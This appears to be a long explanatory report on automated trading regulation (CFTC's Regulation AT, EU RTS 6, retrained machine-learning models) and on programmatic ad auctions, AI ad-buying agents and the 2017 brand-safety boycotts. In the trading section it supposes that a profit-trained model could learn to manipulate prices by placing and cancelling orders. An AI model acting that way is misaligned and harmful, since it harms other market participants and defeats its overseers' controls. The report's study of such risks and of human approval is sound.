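The CFTC began consulting on automated trading in 2013. In December 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the proposal's two most disputed parts. Firms that used algorithms to trade futures over a direct electronic connection would have had to register with the CFTC. They and other registered firms would also have had to store their source code, which CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena.

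The proposal also called for automatic checks on orders at three points: the trading firm, its broker and the exchange.

A trading firm's code contains its strategy, so a competitor who obtained the code could copy the strategy or trade against it. Firms therefore objected strongly to handing over the code without a subpoena, a legal demand they could challenge in court. Brian Quintenz, one of the commissioners, called the idea "likely unconstitutional". Opponents of registration pointed out that many of these firms did not hold customers' money or handle their orders. That objection is reasonable if registration exists to protect customers, but a firm that trades only its own money can still disrupt the market for everyone else.

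The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and another 19 after a public discussion in June 2016, all of which raised concerns. In November 2016 it published a revised version that required checks at two points and let either the trading firm or its broker do the first. It also changed the registration criteria and the source code provisions. Another 27 letters followed, with complaints that the rules were still too detailed, duplicated existing checks and cost more than they were worth. Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets, two groups that favour tighter financial regulation, had instead criticised the original proposal for relying too much on broad principles.

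Access to source code would probably not have prevented a failure like Knight's, because an official who read only the new code would have found nothing wrong. The code would have been more useful to investigators afterwards, when they could get a subpoena anyway. The strongest argument for routine access is that officials might find a strategy designed to mislead other traders before it did much harm, but they would need the time and skill to read a lot of code.

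The CFTC dropped its proposed Regulation AT in June 2020 by three votes to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also ruled out requiring more types of trader to register or demanding source code without a subpoena.

### What replaced it

In December 2020 the CFTC voted four to one to adopt three principles on electronic trading, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). The final text, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies to futures exchanges, not trading firms. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and limit disruptions. It must also run its own automatic checks on all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The rules and checks comply if they are "reasonably designed". Exchanges had 180 days to comply.

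CFTC chairman Heath Tarbert argued that exchanges understand their own risks better than the regulator does. He thought Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls from 2015, even though futures trading had grown by more than 50% since then. The new principles also cover orders typed in by hand, which can be just as damaging as automated ones.

Supporters and opponents largely agreed that the principles would change little. Quintenz voted for the draft and said that it "merely codifies" what exchanges were already doing, which he thought was fine because exchanges have their own reasons to keep their markets working. Behnam (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, objected largely because the principles would change so little, and complained that the CFTC had changed only one word of the draft. He had warned earlier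 that the wording was vague enough for the CFTC to tell exchanges they complied now and interpret the principles differently after the next accident.

Two recent events partly supported his case. On 20 April 2020, the price of a US oil futures contract fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and ended the day at −$37.63 a barrel. It had never been negative before. The fall triggered the exchange's automatic pauses, and Behnam wanted the CFTC to study their performance before settling on new rules. The request was sensible, although he accepted that the causes were not fully known. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, which controls on algorithms could not have prevented.

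In the autumn of 2019, data traffic from Eurodollar futures, a contract on interest rates, had reportedly increased tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought that a required limit on messages could have prevented the episode. Quintenz could also have cited it to support his position, since the exchange solved the problem without being told to, though only after it had occurred. The EU does require firms to limit their messages. It also requires them to test their systems at twice their recent peak, which seems low compared with a tenfold increase, though one firm's messages need not rise as much as a whole market's.

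Dan Berkovitz, who had voted with Behnam against withdrawing Regulation AT, supported the final principles. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, he gave as one reason that exchanges would now have to make rules for the firms that trade on them, as well as protect their own systems.

### Controlling the person, the program, the firm or the exchange

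The rules differ mainly in whom the regulator holds responsible and what that person or company must do before a program starts trading.

| Rule | Who is responsible | Main check before a program trades |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's developer rule | The lead designer, developer or supervisor | An exam on trading rules |
| RTS 6 | The trading firm | Tests, a named person's authorisation and preset limits |
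| Regulation AT (withdrawn) | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Registration, with source code open to officials |
| CFTC principles | The exchange | Whatever the exchange requires |

An exam is easy to enforce because FINRA can check whether a developer has passed without looking at any code. But it tests what the developer knew on one day, and many failures come from a missed server, a wrong threshold or a broken price feed. RTS 6 deals with more of these causes, but its weakness is that the firm designs its own tests and writes its own assessment.

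Exchanges can see orders from every firm, so they are well placed to notice when one is sending far too many. They usually can't tell whether a firm meant to send a particular order, because a $1 billion sale may be a mistake by one firm and routine for another.

Oddly, FINRA's rule also doesn't cover futures. A developer at a broker must pass the exam to build a program that trades a fund following the S&P 500, but the rule doesn't require it for a program that trades futures on the same index, even though the 2010 crash began in those futures.

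### What inspections have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the best evidence on how firms apply RTS 6. It covered ten firms that trade with their own money, and drew on their latest self-assessments, data the FCA requested and meetings with some of the firms.

All ten firms had adequate automatic checks on their orders, and most carried out the required tests with exchanges. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Firms generally introduced algorithms slowly, and the better firms started with small trial trades that staff examined closely. Before using an algorithm that had worked for years in one market in a different market, many firms reviewed it as if it were new. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small.

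The weaknesses were mostly on the human side:

- Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6 altogether, including the training of compliance staff.
- At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people running them.
- Some lists of algorithms didn't name the people allowed to operate them, and some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the limits on orders.
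- Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's tests, and some didn't understand how the supplier had developed them.
- A few people sometimes had to deal with a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

So these firms had done better at installing limits than at making sure someone understood the programs behind them. The FCA used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) with two firms to make sure that problems were fixed. It had sent no further data requests by the time it answered a public enquiry in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

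This is useful evidence about compliance, but it doesn't show whether the rules have made costly errors rarer. Ten firms is a small sample, and the review began with documents that the firms had written about themselves. RTS 6 was in force in May 2022 but did not prevent Citigroup's error that month.

That error caused a brief crash in Nordic shares. In 2024 ESMA and the national regulators checked firms' order controls across the EU. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practices varied and were "not always robust". One problem is that firms may check only the small orders an algorithm sends and not the large order it is splitting up. Suppose the limit is €10 million an order and a trader types €5 billion instead of €5 million. If the algorithm splits that into a thousand orders of €5 million, every one passes. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the large order, each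 small one, and the running total.

The effect of FINRA's exam is even harder to measure. All the developers it covers had to register by the same date, so there is no similar group of unregistered developers to compare them with. Firms also have little reason to publicise errors they catch in time.

### Models that change after approval

Testing and authorising a program makes most sense if the program stays the same until somebody changes it. Many trading firms now use machine-learning models and retrain them on recent data, perhaps every night, so a model may trade differently the next day even though nobody has rewritten the code.

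FINRA's 2016 definition of a significant modification doesn't fit retraining well. It generally covers changes to the code that affect the strategy's logic, such as replacing the index that a strategy follows, but not a switch to another data supplier. Retraining usually changes the model's weights but not the code, so a firm could argue that it isn't a significant modification. The person who supervises the program day to day would still have to be registered.

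RTS 6 doesn't mention AI either, but ESMA has given its view of how the standard applies. ESMA treats anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk as a material change. It says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining or replacing a data feed, and including data feeds makes its approach stricter than FINRA's. ESMA is also worried about small adjustments that add up to a large untested change.

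Suppose a model's average order grows by 1% with each night's retraining, and the firm retests it only when it sees a change of more than 10%. If staff compare each version with the previous day's, they will never see a change of more than 1%, yet after 70 nights the average order will have doubled. If they compare each version with the last one they tested, they will see the change pass 10% on the tenth night. This fix is simple once the firm knows what to measure, but a model can change in ways that average order size doesn't reveal.

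ESMA also says that algorithms should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. A firm has to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. This could be difficult. The FCA found compliance staff who struggled with ordinary algorithms. In card fraud scoring, two methods of explaining the same model often gave different reasons for a score.

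The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't class AI trading systems as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. The EU reviews the list of high-risk systems every year.

Limits on price, order size and total position work the same way however the model reaches its decisions, so they are the most dependable protection against a model that starts trading too much. They are less useful against a model that learns to manipulate prices with orders of normal size. A model trained only to make a profit might learn, without anyone intending it, that placing and cancelling orders moves the price in its favour. The FCA found that some firms considered this sort of misconduct mainly when reviewing completed trades rather than when testing the algorithm. RTS 6 requires automatic surveillance for signs of manipulation, but if people are involved in producing the alerts,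 they can arrive as late as the end of the next trading day, when the model may already have been retrained again.

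## Online ad auctions: what is decided in a tenth of a second and what people decide

Software on ad exchanges buys ad space one page view at a time, much as trading programs buy shares. On the NYSE, machines took over trades that specialists had completed by hand, but nobody had ever approved individual views of an ad. Advertisers used to approve where their ads would appear, and the auctions largely ended that.

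### From signed orders to auctions

*Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2016) dates the first banner ad to 27 October 1994, when the website HotWired ran one for AT&T. Advertisers bought such space much as they bought magazine pages, and someone signed an order naming the publication, dates, number of views and price. According to a software vendor's description, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI-to-AI communication could change how ads are bought and sold*, salespeople in this system passed requests between clients and internal teams, and email chains and manual approvals slowed the process.

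A buyer who signed for a million ad views knew which publication would run the ads but not who would see them. A view doesn't exist until somebody opens the page, so the buyer had no individual views to approve when signing.

As websites multiplied, thousands of ad networks began selling space on them, and advertisers had to set up a separate campaign on each network. Ad exchanges, which appeared around 2005, connected the networks and auctioned each view while the page was loading. Advertisers could now choose which readers to reach rather than which pages to appear on. If a shopper leaves a $150 pair of shoes in an online basket, the shop can bid to show that shopper the shoes again on other websites, and may have little preference about which ones.

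According to the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, OpenRTB, the common format for these auctions, began in November 2010 as an effort by several companies to standardize how they exchanged block lists. Version 1.0, released that December, was a block list specification. By the time of IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), the standard covered automated trading across many platforms and devices.

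### One auction in 100 milliseconds

The steps below follow Wang and colleagues. The deadline is 100 milliseconds after the exchange asks for bids. The times in between are invented to show how a buyer might divide that period.

1. A reader opens a page. Code on the page asks for an ad, and the publisher's selling software passes the request to an exchange.
2. At 0 milliseconds, the exchange sends a bid request to the platforms that buy for advertisers. The request might describe a man in London using Firefox at 6 p.m., and give the page's address.
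3. At 10 milliseconds, the request reaches a buying platform. The platform looks up the reader's past behaviour, sometimes from an outside data company, and drops the campaigns that don't fit, for instance because the reader has already seen the ad too often.
4. At 30 milliseconds, a model predicts how likely the reader is to click on each remaining ad.
5. At 50 milliseconds, the platform sets a price for each ad and picks the best one.
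6. At 70 milliseconds, it sends its bid, or an empty response if it doesn't want the view.
7. At 100 milliseconds, the exchange stops waiting, picks the winner and notifies it.
8. The reader's browser fetches and displays the ad, and tracking software records any click.

Google measures its deadline from sending the request to receiving the reply, so travel time leaves the bidder less time to process the request. Light in optical fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States, so a round trip would use 40% of a 100-millisecond deadline. Bidders who want to show ads to people on both coasts therefore usually need servers on both. In 2014, Google offered bidders who rented its cloud computers the full 100 milliseconds for processing (Google 2014).

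Publishers set deadlines too. Prebid, whose software lets publishers collect bids from several sources, warns them that a short deadline shuts out bids and that a long one makes some readers leave before the ad arrives. It suggests giving auctions on its servers 50% to 75% of the total time, so a page that waits one second would allow them 500 to 750 milliseconds.

When a bidder gets more requests than it can handle, it does better to decline some immediately than to queue them all, because the queue eventually makes every answer late. PPC Land reports that Google sends fewer requests to a bidder whose error rate exceeds 15%.

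Human approval would be impossible here even without a deadline. Wang and colleagues cite Turn, a buying platform that reported handling 2.5 million ad impressions a second at its busiest. If each approval took two minutes, Turn would have needed 300 million people working at once.

### Setting the price

The basic calculation multiplies the value of a click, *v*, by the predicted chance of a click, *r*:

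$$b = v \times r$$

If a click is worth $1.50 to the advertiser and the model predicts a 0.2% chance of one, the view is worth 0.002 × $1.50 = $0.003. Ad prices are normally quoted per thousand views, so the bid is $3 per thousand.

Whether an advertiser should bid the full $3 that a thousand views are worth to it depends on the type of auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is $2.40, an advertiser who bids $3 pays $2.40 and gains 60 cents per thousand views, while one who bids $2 loses the auction and misses that gain. If the best rival bid is $4, an advertiser who bids $5 pays $4 for views worth $3. Bidding the true value is therefore the best strategy for an advertiser with no budget limit.

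In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an advertiser who bids $3 for something worth $3 gains nothing. If the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, a bid of *b* dollars wins with probability *b*/10 and makes a profit of 3 − *b* dollars if it wins. The expected profit is the product of the two, which is largest at a bid of $1.50. Wang and colleagues treated second-price auctions as the norm, but much of the industry has since moved to first-price. According to PPC Land, a field in each OpenRTB request gives the pricing rule.

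A limited budget also lowers the best bid. Suppose an advertiser would spend twice its daily budget by bidding its full value in second-price auctions. It could bid in full and stop at midday, which buys half the views for half the money. Or it could multiply every bid by 0.71 and keep buying all day. If rival bids are spread evenly, the number of views won is proportional to the bid and the total cost is proportional to its square. The lower bids would then win 71% of the views for the same amount of money, because the advertiser gives up the most expensive ones.

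### When the prediction is wrong

Suppose the model overestimates the chance of a click tenfold, at 2%. The software bids $30 per thousand views, or 3 cents a view, and probably wins nearly every auction. If 1,000 suitable views come up every second in first-price auctions, the campaign spends $30 a second and uses up a daily budget of $1,000 in 33 seconds.

A pacing rule spreads the budget over the day. If the software caps hourly spending at one twenty-fourth of a $1,000 budget, the campaign spends at most about $42 in the first hour. After three hours it has spent $125 on about 4,200 views and received about eight clicks, at $15 each. Someone who reads the report at that point can stop the campaign with $875 left. The advertiser's budget stops the bidding when it runs out, whereas the limit on Knight Capital's account was not connected to its orders.

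Wang and colleagues describe two common ways to pace a campaign. In *throttling*, the software enters only a fraction of the auctions and adjusts that fraction over time. If a campaign spent $50 in a period when it should have spent $40, and nothing else changes, it enters 20% fewer auctions in the next period. In *bid modification*, the software raises or lowers its bids. Both methods react to money already spent, so a sudden error also calls for a firm cap. They detect spending that is too fast, but not whether the prediction is wrong.

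Google also rejects bids above $5,000 per thousand views to protect itself and its partners from bugs and misconfigured software. This limit would block a $3 million bid from someone who meant to bid $3 but confused dollars with millionths of a dollar. But the limit is 1,667 times the correct bid in this example, so it would not block a tenfold error.

An error in the other direction costs nothing directly, but is harder to find. If the model underrates a group of readers, the software bids too little, rarely wins and gets few clicks that could correct the estimate. Fraud models have a similar problem with purchases that analysts never check.

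### What people do

People do their work before the auctions and after them:

- They choose the audience, dates and budget, and decide what a click or a sale is worth.
- They approve the advertisement itself once, after which it can appear millions of times. Exchanges check it too, and Google discards bids that contain an ad it has disapproved.
- They keep lists of websites where the ad may or may not appear, which became far more important after the boycotts of 2017.
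- They read reports on where the ads ran and what they cost, and move money between campaigns.
- They claim refunds for views that came from bots or other fraudulent traffic.

In ad auctions, people set the rules, approve ads and campaigns in advance, and review results afterward. They handle almost no exceptions. A bank can afford to have an analyst check a doubtful $500 purchase, but no one would pay a person to consider an ad view worth a third of a cent. In doubtful cases, the software can simply not bid.

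No one approves each place where an ad appears. The obstacle is the number of sites rather than the auction's deadline, since someone could check a website a week before a reader opens it. In the third quarter of 2026, the more efficient half of the advertisers in one study bought views on 63,420 websites and apps, according to Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*. At one minute per site, one employee would need about 132 working days to check them all. A large advertiser could pay for that, but sites also publish new pages all the time, so approving a site guarantees less than approving a page in a magazine.

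Some buyers would like to know more about where their ads go. In IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a survey about online video, 67% of buyers had limited or no confidence in the quality of the internet television space they bought in open auctions. Even for the most trusted buying methods, including orders placed directly with a seller, the figure was 43%.

### Where the money goes

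For a 2023 study, the Association of National Advertisers, which represents US advertisers, examined $123 million that 21 advertisers spent on 35.5 billion ad views. About 36 cents of each dollar bought a view that met the association's standard of reaching a real person on a reasonable site.

The latest update, for the third quarter of 2026, covers $175.5 million, 23.1 billion views and 102 advertisers. Digiday reports the results:

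| Share of spending | 2023 study | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees of the buying and selling platforms | 29% | 28.5% |
| Views that were invisible, unmeasurable, fraudulent or on made-for-advertising sites | 35% | 28.5% |
| Views that met the standard | 36% | 43.1% |

Made-for-advertising sites, which exist mainly to carry ads, took 15% of spending in 2023. According to Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown*, advertisers were buying space on them without knowing it. By the third quarter of 2026, the sites' share had fallen to 0.4%. This drop is the clearest sign that advertisers can cut some of this waste once someone checks where their ads run.

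The two columns are only roughly comparable. Internet television, which the 2023 study of the open web did not cover, accounted for 41.6% of spending in the latest figures. ANA may also have changed its measure. ANA (2025) reported a share of 47.1%, up 11 points since 2023, but nine months later ANA (2026) called 45.1% a record.

The largest loss after fees is now the 19.1% of spending on views that nobody could measure. The advertiser can't find out whether these views were fraudulent or useless. Detected fraud was only 0.1% of spending, so refunds for fraudulent traffic would recover very little. Better records help more. In British research cited by Digiday, the share of spending that auditors could not account for fell from 15% to 3% as they got better access to the records of individual auctions. In mid-2025, only 21 of the 39 participants in the ANA's study had full access to such records.

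The number of sites an advertiser buys on is not much of a guide to its efficiency. In the second quarter of 2026, the more efficient advertisers bought on about 19,000 fewer sites and apps than the others, but in the third quarter they bought on nearly 26,000 more. These figures give little support to the idea that advertisers should choose fewer sites and look at each one, though which sites people choose may matter more than how many.

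Automatic quality checks can also miss what a person might notice. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body against ad fraud, worked with ANA to study "AI slop", mass-produced content made mainly by AI with little value to readers. TAG (2026) found that sites with such content received between 1.3% and 2.4% of spending on the open web, and 13.84% of one advertiser's spending. These sites had less detected fraud and more visible ads than ordinary sites. Advertisers also paid more for them, at $7.08 per thousand views that met the standard, compared with $6.15 for ordinary sites. The checks measured whether a person could see the ad but did not assess whether the page was worth visiting.

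### AI agents that buy ads

Since 2025, advertising companies have been building AI agents to handle tasks surrounding the auction, such as finding ad space, agreeing a price and setting up campaigns. These tasks used to take people hours or days, so a person still has time to approve them.

Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. It gives buyers' software agents a common language for searching a publisher's ad space, ordering campaigns and getting reports on them. A request can take seconds or, according to PPC Land, hours or days, partly so that a person at the publisher can approve it. In Prebid's seller software, an order waits if the publisher requires manual approval or nobody has approved the ad. Otherwise it goes live on its start date. With Prebid's *update_media_buy*, publishers can also require approval for changes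 to a running order.

These approvals belong to the seller, although the buyer's money is at stake. An example order in Scope3's documentation shows how the buyer can be protected. Its $25,000 budget is spread evenly over time with a cap of $1,000 a day, and the order passes through a "pending approval" stage. If the agent has misunderstood its instructions and someone notices after a day, the buyer has lost at most 4% of the budget. The order also names the seller, the sports broadcaster ESPN, so a person who approves an order like this knows roughly where the ads will appear, as with the old signed orders. A person who approves a campaign that an agent has set up for the open auctions doesn't get that information.

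IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, named its own set of protocols AAMP in February 2026. Version 2.3, from July, has a stricter rule about spending. Winslow reports in *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* that any process that commits money must be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result, and that a person must approve spending outside set value limits. A language model can recommend a purchase, but ordinary software has to carry it out. A limit on each order can miss a large purchase split into small ones, as with the trading algorithms that worried ESMA, so the software also has to add up the total.

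AAMP can also restore approval of sellers. According to IAB Tech Lab's *IAB Diligence Platform*, the buying agent can check that the buyer has explicitly approved a seller before it completes a deal. People would approve each seller once, in advance, much as EU banks now check customers instead of payments. The feature is off by default.

AAMP does not change the timing inside the auction, where no person takes part. Agents can run there as sealed programs that communicate only with the software in charge, which can reject any change they propose. IAB Tech Lab claims that this cuts delays by 90%, according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026).

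Rijo finds that nearly every agent product in advertising so far either recommends an action or waits for approval. On X, for example, agents can use ten tools that change live accounts, but every campaign they create starts paused. An executive at the ad technology company Freewheel said in Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future* that most systems have a person approve everything or have very specific controls, because the agents "make mistakes". The agency InterMedia buys television ads through Anthropic's Claude, but people make the final decisions, according to AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?*.

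In an IAB Europe survey, 36 of 47 respondents either didn't use a buying agent day to day or used one that people direct or plan alongside, according to Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it*. The people who approve an agent's actions may not be well prepared. Among organisations that trained their staff in AI, fewer than a quarter taught them how to check those actions and when to step in.

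## The 2017 brand-safety boycotts and the return of human selection

Companies that bought ads through automated auctions often didn't know which websites and videos carried them. In early 2017, newspapers reported where the ads were appearing, and hundreds of companies suspended their advertising with Google. Some then went back to having people choose where their ads could run. The industry uses the term *brand safety* for keeping ads away from content that could embarrass the advertiser.

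### The Times investigation and the boycott

On 9 February 2017, The Times (2017) reported that ads for hundreds of Western brands were running on extremist websites and YouTube videos. An ad for the new Mercedes E-Class appeared a few seconds into a video that showed the Isis flag and played a song praising jihad. The hospice charity Marie Curie had an ad on a video from Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. Waitrose and the V&A museum had ads on the website of Britain First, a far-right party.

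YouTube ads generally paid $5 to $8 per 1,000 clicks or views, and the person who posted the video got 55% of the revenue, so some of the brands' money was probably reaching extremists. Anyone could post a video, but earning money from it required Google's approval, which took from a few days to a few weeks. Google did not have to decide in real time and could have checked carefully, yet it had apparently approved supporters of extremism. An expert on online extremism told The Times that the number of extremist accounts could overwhelm social networks.

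Within days, Jaguar Land Rover suspended all its UK digital ads (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Jaguar Land Rover Suspends UK Digital Ads After Terror Funding Allegations*, 2017), and Thomson Reuters halted some of its automated ads (The Baron, *Thomson Reuters halts digital ads after 'funding terrorism' report*, 2017). The boycott grew in March, after The Times found more ads on videos by hate preachers. By 21 March more than 250 companies had suspended advertising with Google, with Volkswagen, Toyota and Tesco the latest to join (Mostrous, *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content*, 2017). Google apologised and promised safer default settings, simpler ways to exclude sites and channels, and more staff to review videos. AT&T, Verizon and other American advertisers withdrew that week.

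The Times had a commercial interest in the story. Press Gazette pointed out that online advertising growth had levelled off for many British newspapers while advertisers spent more with Google and Facebook. But Google removed some of the videos that The Times showed it, and its apology leaves little doubt about the newspaper's basic finding.

### Why nobody had noticed

The software targeted readers and showed them ads on the sites they visited. In The Times's example, somebody who visited the Mercedes website in February might see a Mercedes ad on a hate site in April, though nobody at Mercedes had chosen that site. The company's agencies kept a blacklist of terms to avoid, but it had missed these videos.

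The amounts were also too small to stand out. If an advertiser pays $8 per 1,000 views and its ad appears 10,000 times on an extremist video, that costs $80, or 0.008% of a $1 million campaign. A report of the campaign's total views, clicks and cost wouldn't reveal this, and it would be hard to spot in a full list of thousands of sites. The people who watched such videos were presumably also less likely than most to complain about the ads.

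Some agencies had little reason to check more closely. Many did not disclose their profit margins, and contracts often denied clients the right to audit them. One source had told the Association of National Advertisers that an agency could buy $30 million of ad space and charge the client $50 million without the client knowing. The agencies that responded to The Times denied wrongdoing. GroupM, the buying arm of the agency group WPP, said that clients could choose between fully auditable costs and a guaranteed price without full audit rights. Some clients had apparently chosen the guaranteed price.

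Two years earlier, another newspaper investigation had already found ads for British brands on sites about child abuse and bestiality. An ad for the Royal Ascot races appeared on one of them, apparently because the site used the word "horse" so often. The brands removed their ads from those sites, but most of the industry kept buying ad space the same way.

### JPMorgan Chase checks 12,000 sites

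JPMorgan Chase learned from a New York Times reporter that one of its ads had appeared on a site called "Hillary 4 Prison". According to Talking Biz News, the reporter sent the bank's chief marketing officer, Kristin Lemkau, a screenshot of the ad for its private client services among lewd images and sensational political headlines.

The bank's ads were then appearing on about 400,000 sites a month. WARC, a marketing research company, describes how the bank shortened the list:

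1. The bank looked at 30 days of results and found that only 12,000 sites, or 3%, had led to any activity beyond the ad being on the page.
2. An employee clicked on each of the 12,000 to see whether the bank wanted to advertise there. The Ladders, a careers website, says it was an intern.
3. The employee rejected 7,000, which left 5,000.

At a minute per site, one person could check 12,000 sites in 200 hours, or five working weeks. Checking all 400,000 would have taken more than three years. Using the data to narrow the list made the job small enough for one person, but it also excluded 388,000 sites that nobody had looked at, probably including some good ones.

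The employee rejected 58% of the sites that had passed the data-based test. This is the best evidence for having a person review sites, since a click doesn't show whether a bank would want its name on the page. But a person can be too cautious, and nobody outside the bank checked the rejections.

Lemkau said that the price of ad views and the visibility of the ads had barely changed, but that it had "only been a few days". Six months later the bank was advertising on about 10,000 sites, according to Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March*. A manager at a buying platform guessed that publishers had asked to be included.

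He also explained that a short list can work because the most popular sites have far more traffic than the rest, and most of them were probably on the bank's list already. If a bank wants 100 million views a month and its approved sites offer two billion, it can buy everything it needs without the other 395,000 sites. That might not hold if every advertiser did the same, because they would all bid for the same space and raise its price.

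YouTube was harder, since a site-by-site list doesn't distinguish one channel from another. The bank stayed off YouTube for about six months. When it returned, it had built an algorithm to grade individual channels for suitability, according to Digiday's *'It's certainly never going to end'*. Its staff were again setting rules there for software to apply.

### Procter & Gamble cuts its spending

Procter & Gamble (P&G), then the world's biggest advertiser, cut its digital advertising by more than $100 million between April and June 2017. It aimed the cuts at ads that might reach bots or appear beside objectionable content. Fox Business' *P&G Cuts More Than $100 Million in 'Largely Ineffective' Digital Ads* reports that finance chief Jon Moeller saw no reduction in growth and concluded the spending had been "largely ineffective". Comparable sales rose 2% in the quarter, the same as over the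 full year.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The Drum (2017), a marketing magazine, cites an estimate of $140 million for the cut and gives the quarter's sales as $16.1 billion. If each dollar of advertising had brought in a dollar of sales that quarter, the cut would have lowered growth by about 0.9 percentage points. Sales growth can easily vary that much for other reasons. Online sales, for example, rose 30% and made up just over 5% of the business, according to DMA's *P&G Throws Down The Digital Ad Spend Gauntlet* (2017). They would have added about 1.2 points to growth, so if their growth had recently accelerated, it could have hidden a loss elsewhere.

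Detergent advertising may also take years to affect sales, and P&G measured only one quarter. The company was fighting the activist investor Nelson Peltz at the time, which gave its managers a reason to present the cuts as harmless. P&G doesn't seem to have moved all the money to television, because its total advertising fell by $125 million, to $7.12 billion, in the year to June (Spanier, 2017, *P&G global adspend falls to 11-year low after digital cuts*).

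A proper test would compare similar groups at the same time. P&G could have stopped the suspect ads in a randomly chosen half of its sales regions and kept them in the rest. JPMorgan could have shown its ads on the short list to some customers and on the long list to others. Neither company reported doing this. Their figures still make a large, immediate loss unlikely, and JPMorgan's claim about prices is more believable than a claim about sales, because a buyer can see within days what ad views cost. Ads shown to bots need no sales test if the company has identified the bots correctly.

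### Lists, verification firms and YouTube's new rules

Before 2017 most advertisers relied on blocklists, so their ads could run on any site not on the list. With a list of permitted sites, such as JPMorgan's, ads run only on sites that somebody has added. Somebody has to keep that list up to date, and new publishers get no ads until somebody notices them.

Many advertisers also pay verification firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. Before the bid, the buying software uses the firm's ratings to avoid certain pages. This saves the advertiser from buying space on them, but it relies on what the firm already knows about each page. After the bid, code attached to the ad can examine the page as it loads and block the ad or report a problem, though by then the advertiser has usually paid for the space.

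Refunds are a weak substitute for these checks. Morris (2017) reported in August that Google had given hundreds of advertisers refunds for fake traffic, but the refunds covered only 7% to 10% of what they had spent. The rest had already gone to site owners and middlemen.

In early 2018, YouTube tightened its rules for earning money from ads, requiring a channel to have at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. It also said that people would review the videos in its premium package, which sold ads on its most popular channels. Human review was practical there because the package covered a tiny part of the site.

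#### Who paid for the caution

The subscriber rule excluded small channels regardless of their content. Someone with 900 subscribers and a series on mending bicycles lost ad income, just as extremists did.

Keyword filters tend to penalise publishers that cover serious news. Advertisers often block pages that contain words such as "attack" or "shooting", and a crude filter treats a report about a terrorist's video the same as the video itself. The Times's own investigation contains the words "Isis", "rape" and "terrorist", so such a filter would have kept ads off it. A person could immediately distinguish the report from the video, but nobody reads each new article before the auction.

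### Later failures

In February 2019 Nestlé, Disney and others suspended advertising on YouTube because their ads were running on videos that paedophiles were exploiting, according to a press summary by the UK Home Office (2019). The paedophiles had reportedly used the comments section, so a reviewer who watched only the video might have found nothing wrong.

In early 2024, the advertising research firm Adalytics looked at made-for-advertising sites. Its report *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* says that one large brand had spent more than $10 million on them. Many companies believed they were protected from such sites. As in 2017, outsiders found the problem by looking at the pages where the ads ran.

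### GARM and the antitrust dispute

Advertisers who decide separately what counts as unsafe all repeat the same work. In 2019 members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), including P&G, Mars and Unilever, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop shared standards. Its "brand safety floor" listed content unfit for any advertising. The first categories, such as online piracy and spam, were uncontroversial. GARM added misinformation in June 2022, according to a regulator's complaint summarised by the law firm Proskauer.

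A shared standard can also cut a website off from many advertisers at once. Many companies left Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In July 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee concluded that GARM had likely broken antitrust law, as reported in MediaPost's *In GARM's Way*. In *Delusion of Collusion*, the committee's Democrats accuse the majority of picking documents selectively and describe GARM as a "pro-competitive effort" to deal with a real risk to brands.

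X sued the WFA and several advertisers in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott that had cost it billions of dollars. Two days later, before any court had ruled on its conduct, GARM said it would halt its activities because it couldn't afford to fight the suit (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

X argued that the advertisers had acted against their own economic interests, which would suggest coordination. The advertisers replied that each had independently decided to withhold advertising because Musk had fired the employees who kept the site suitable for family brands. In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case, finding that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers (Scarcella, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*).

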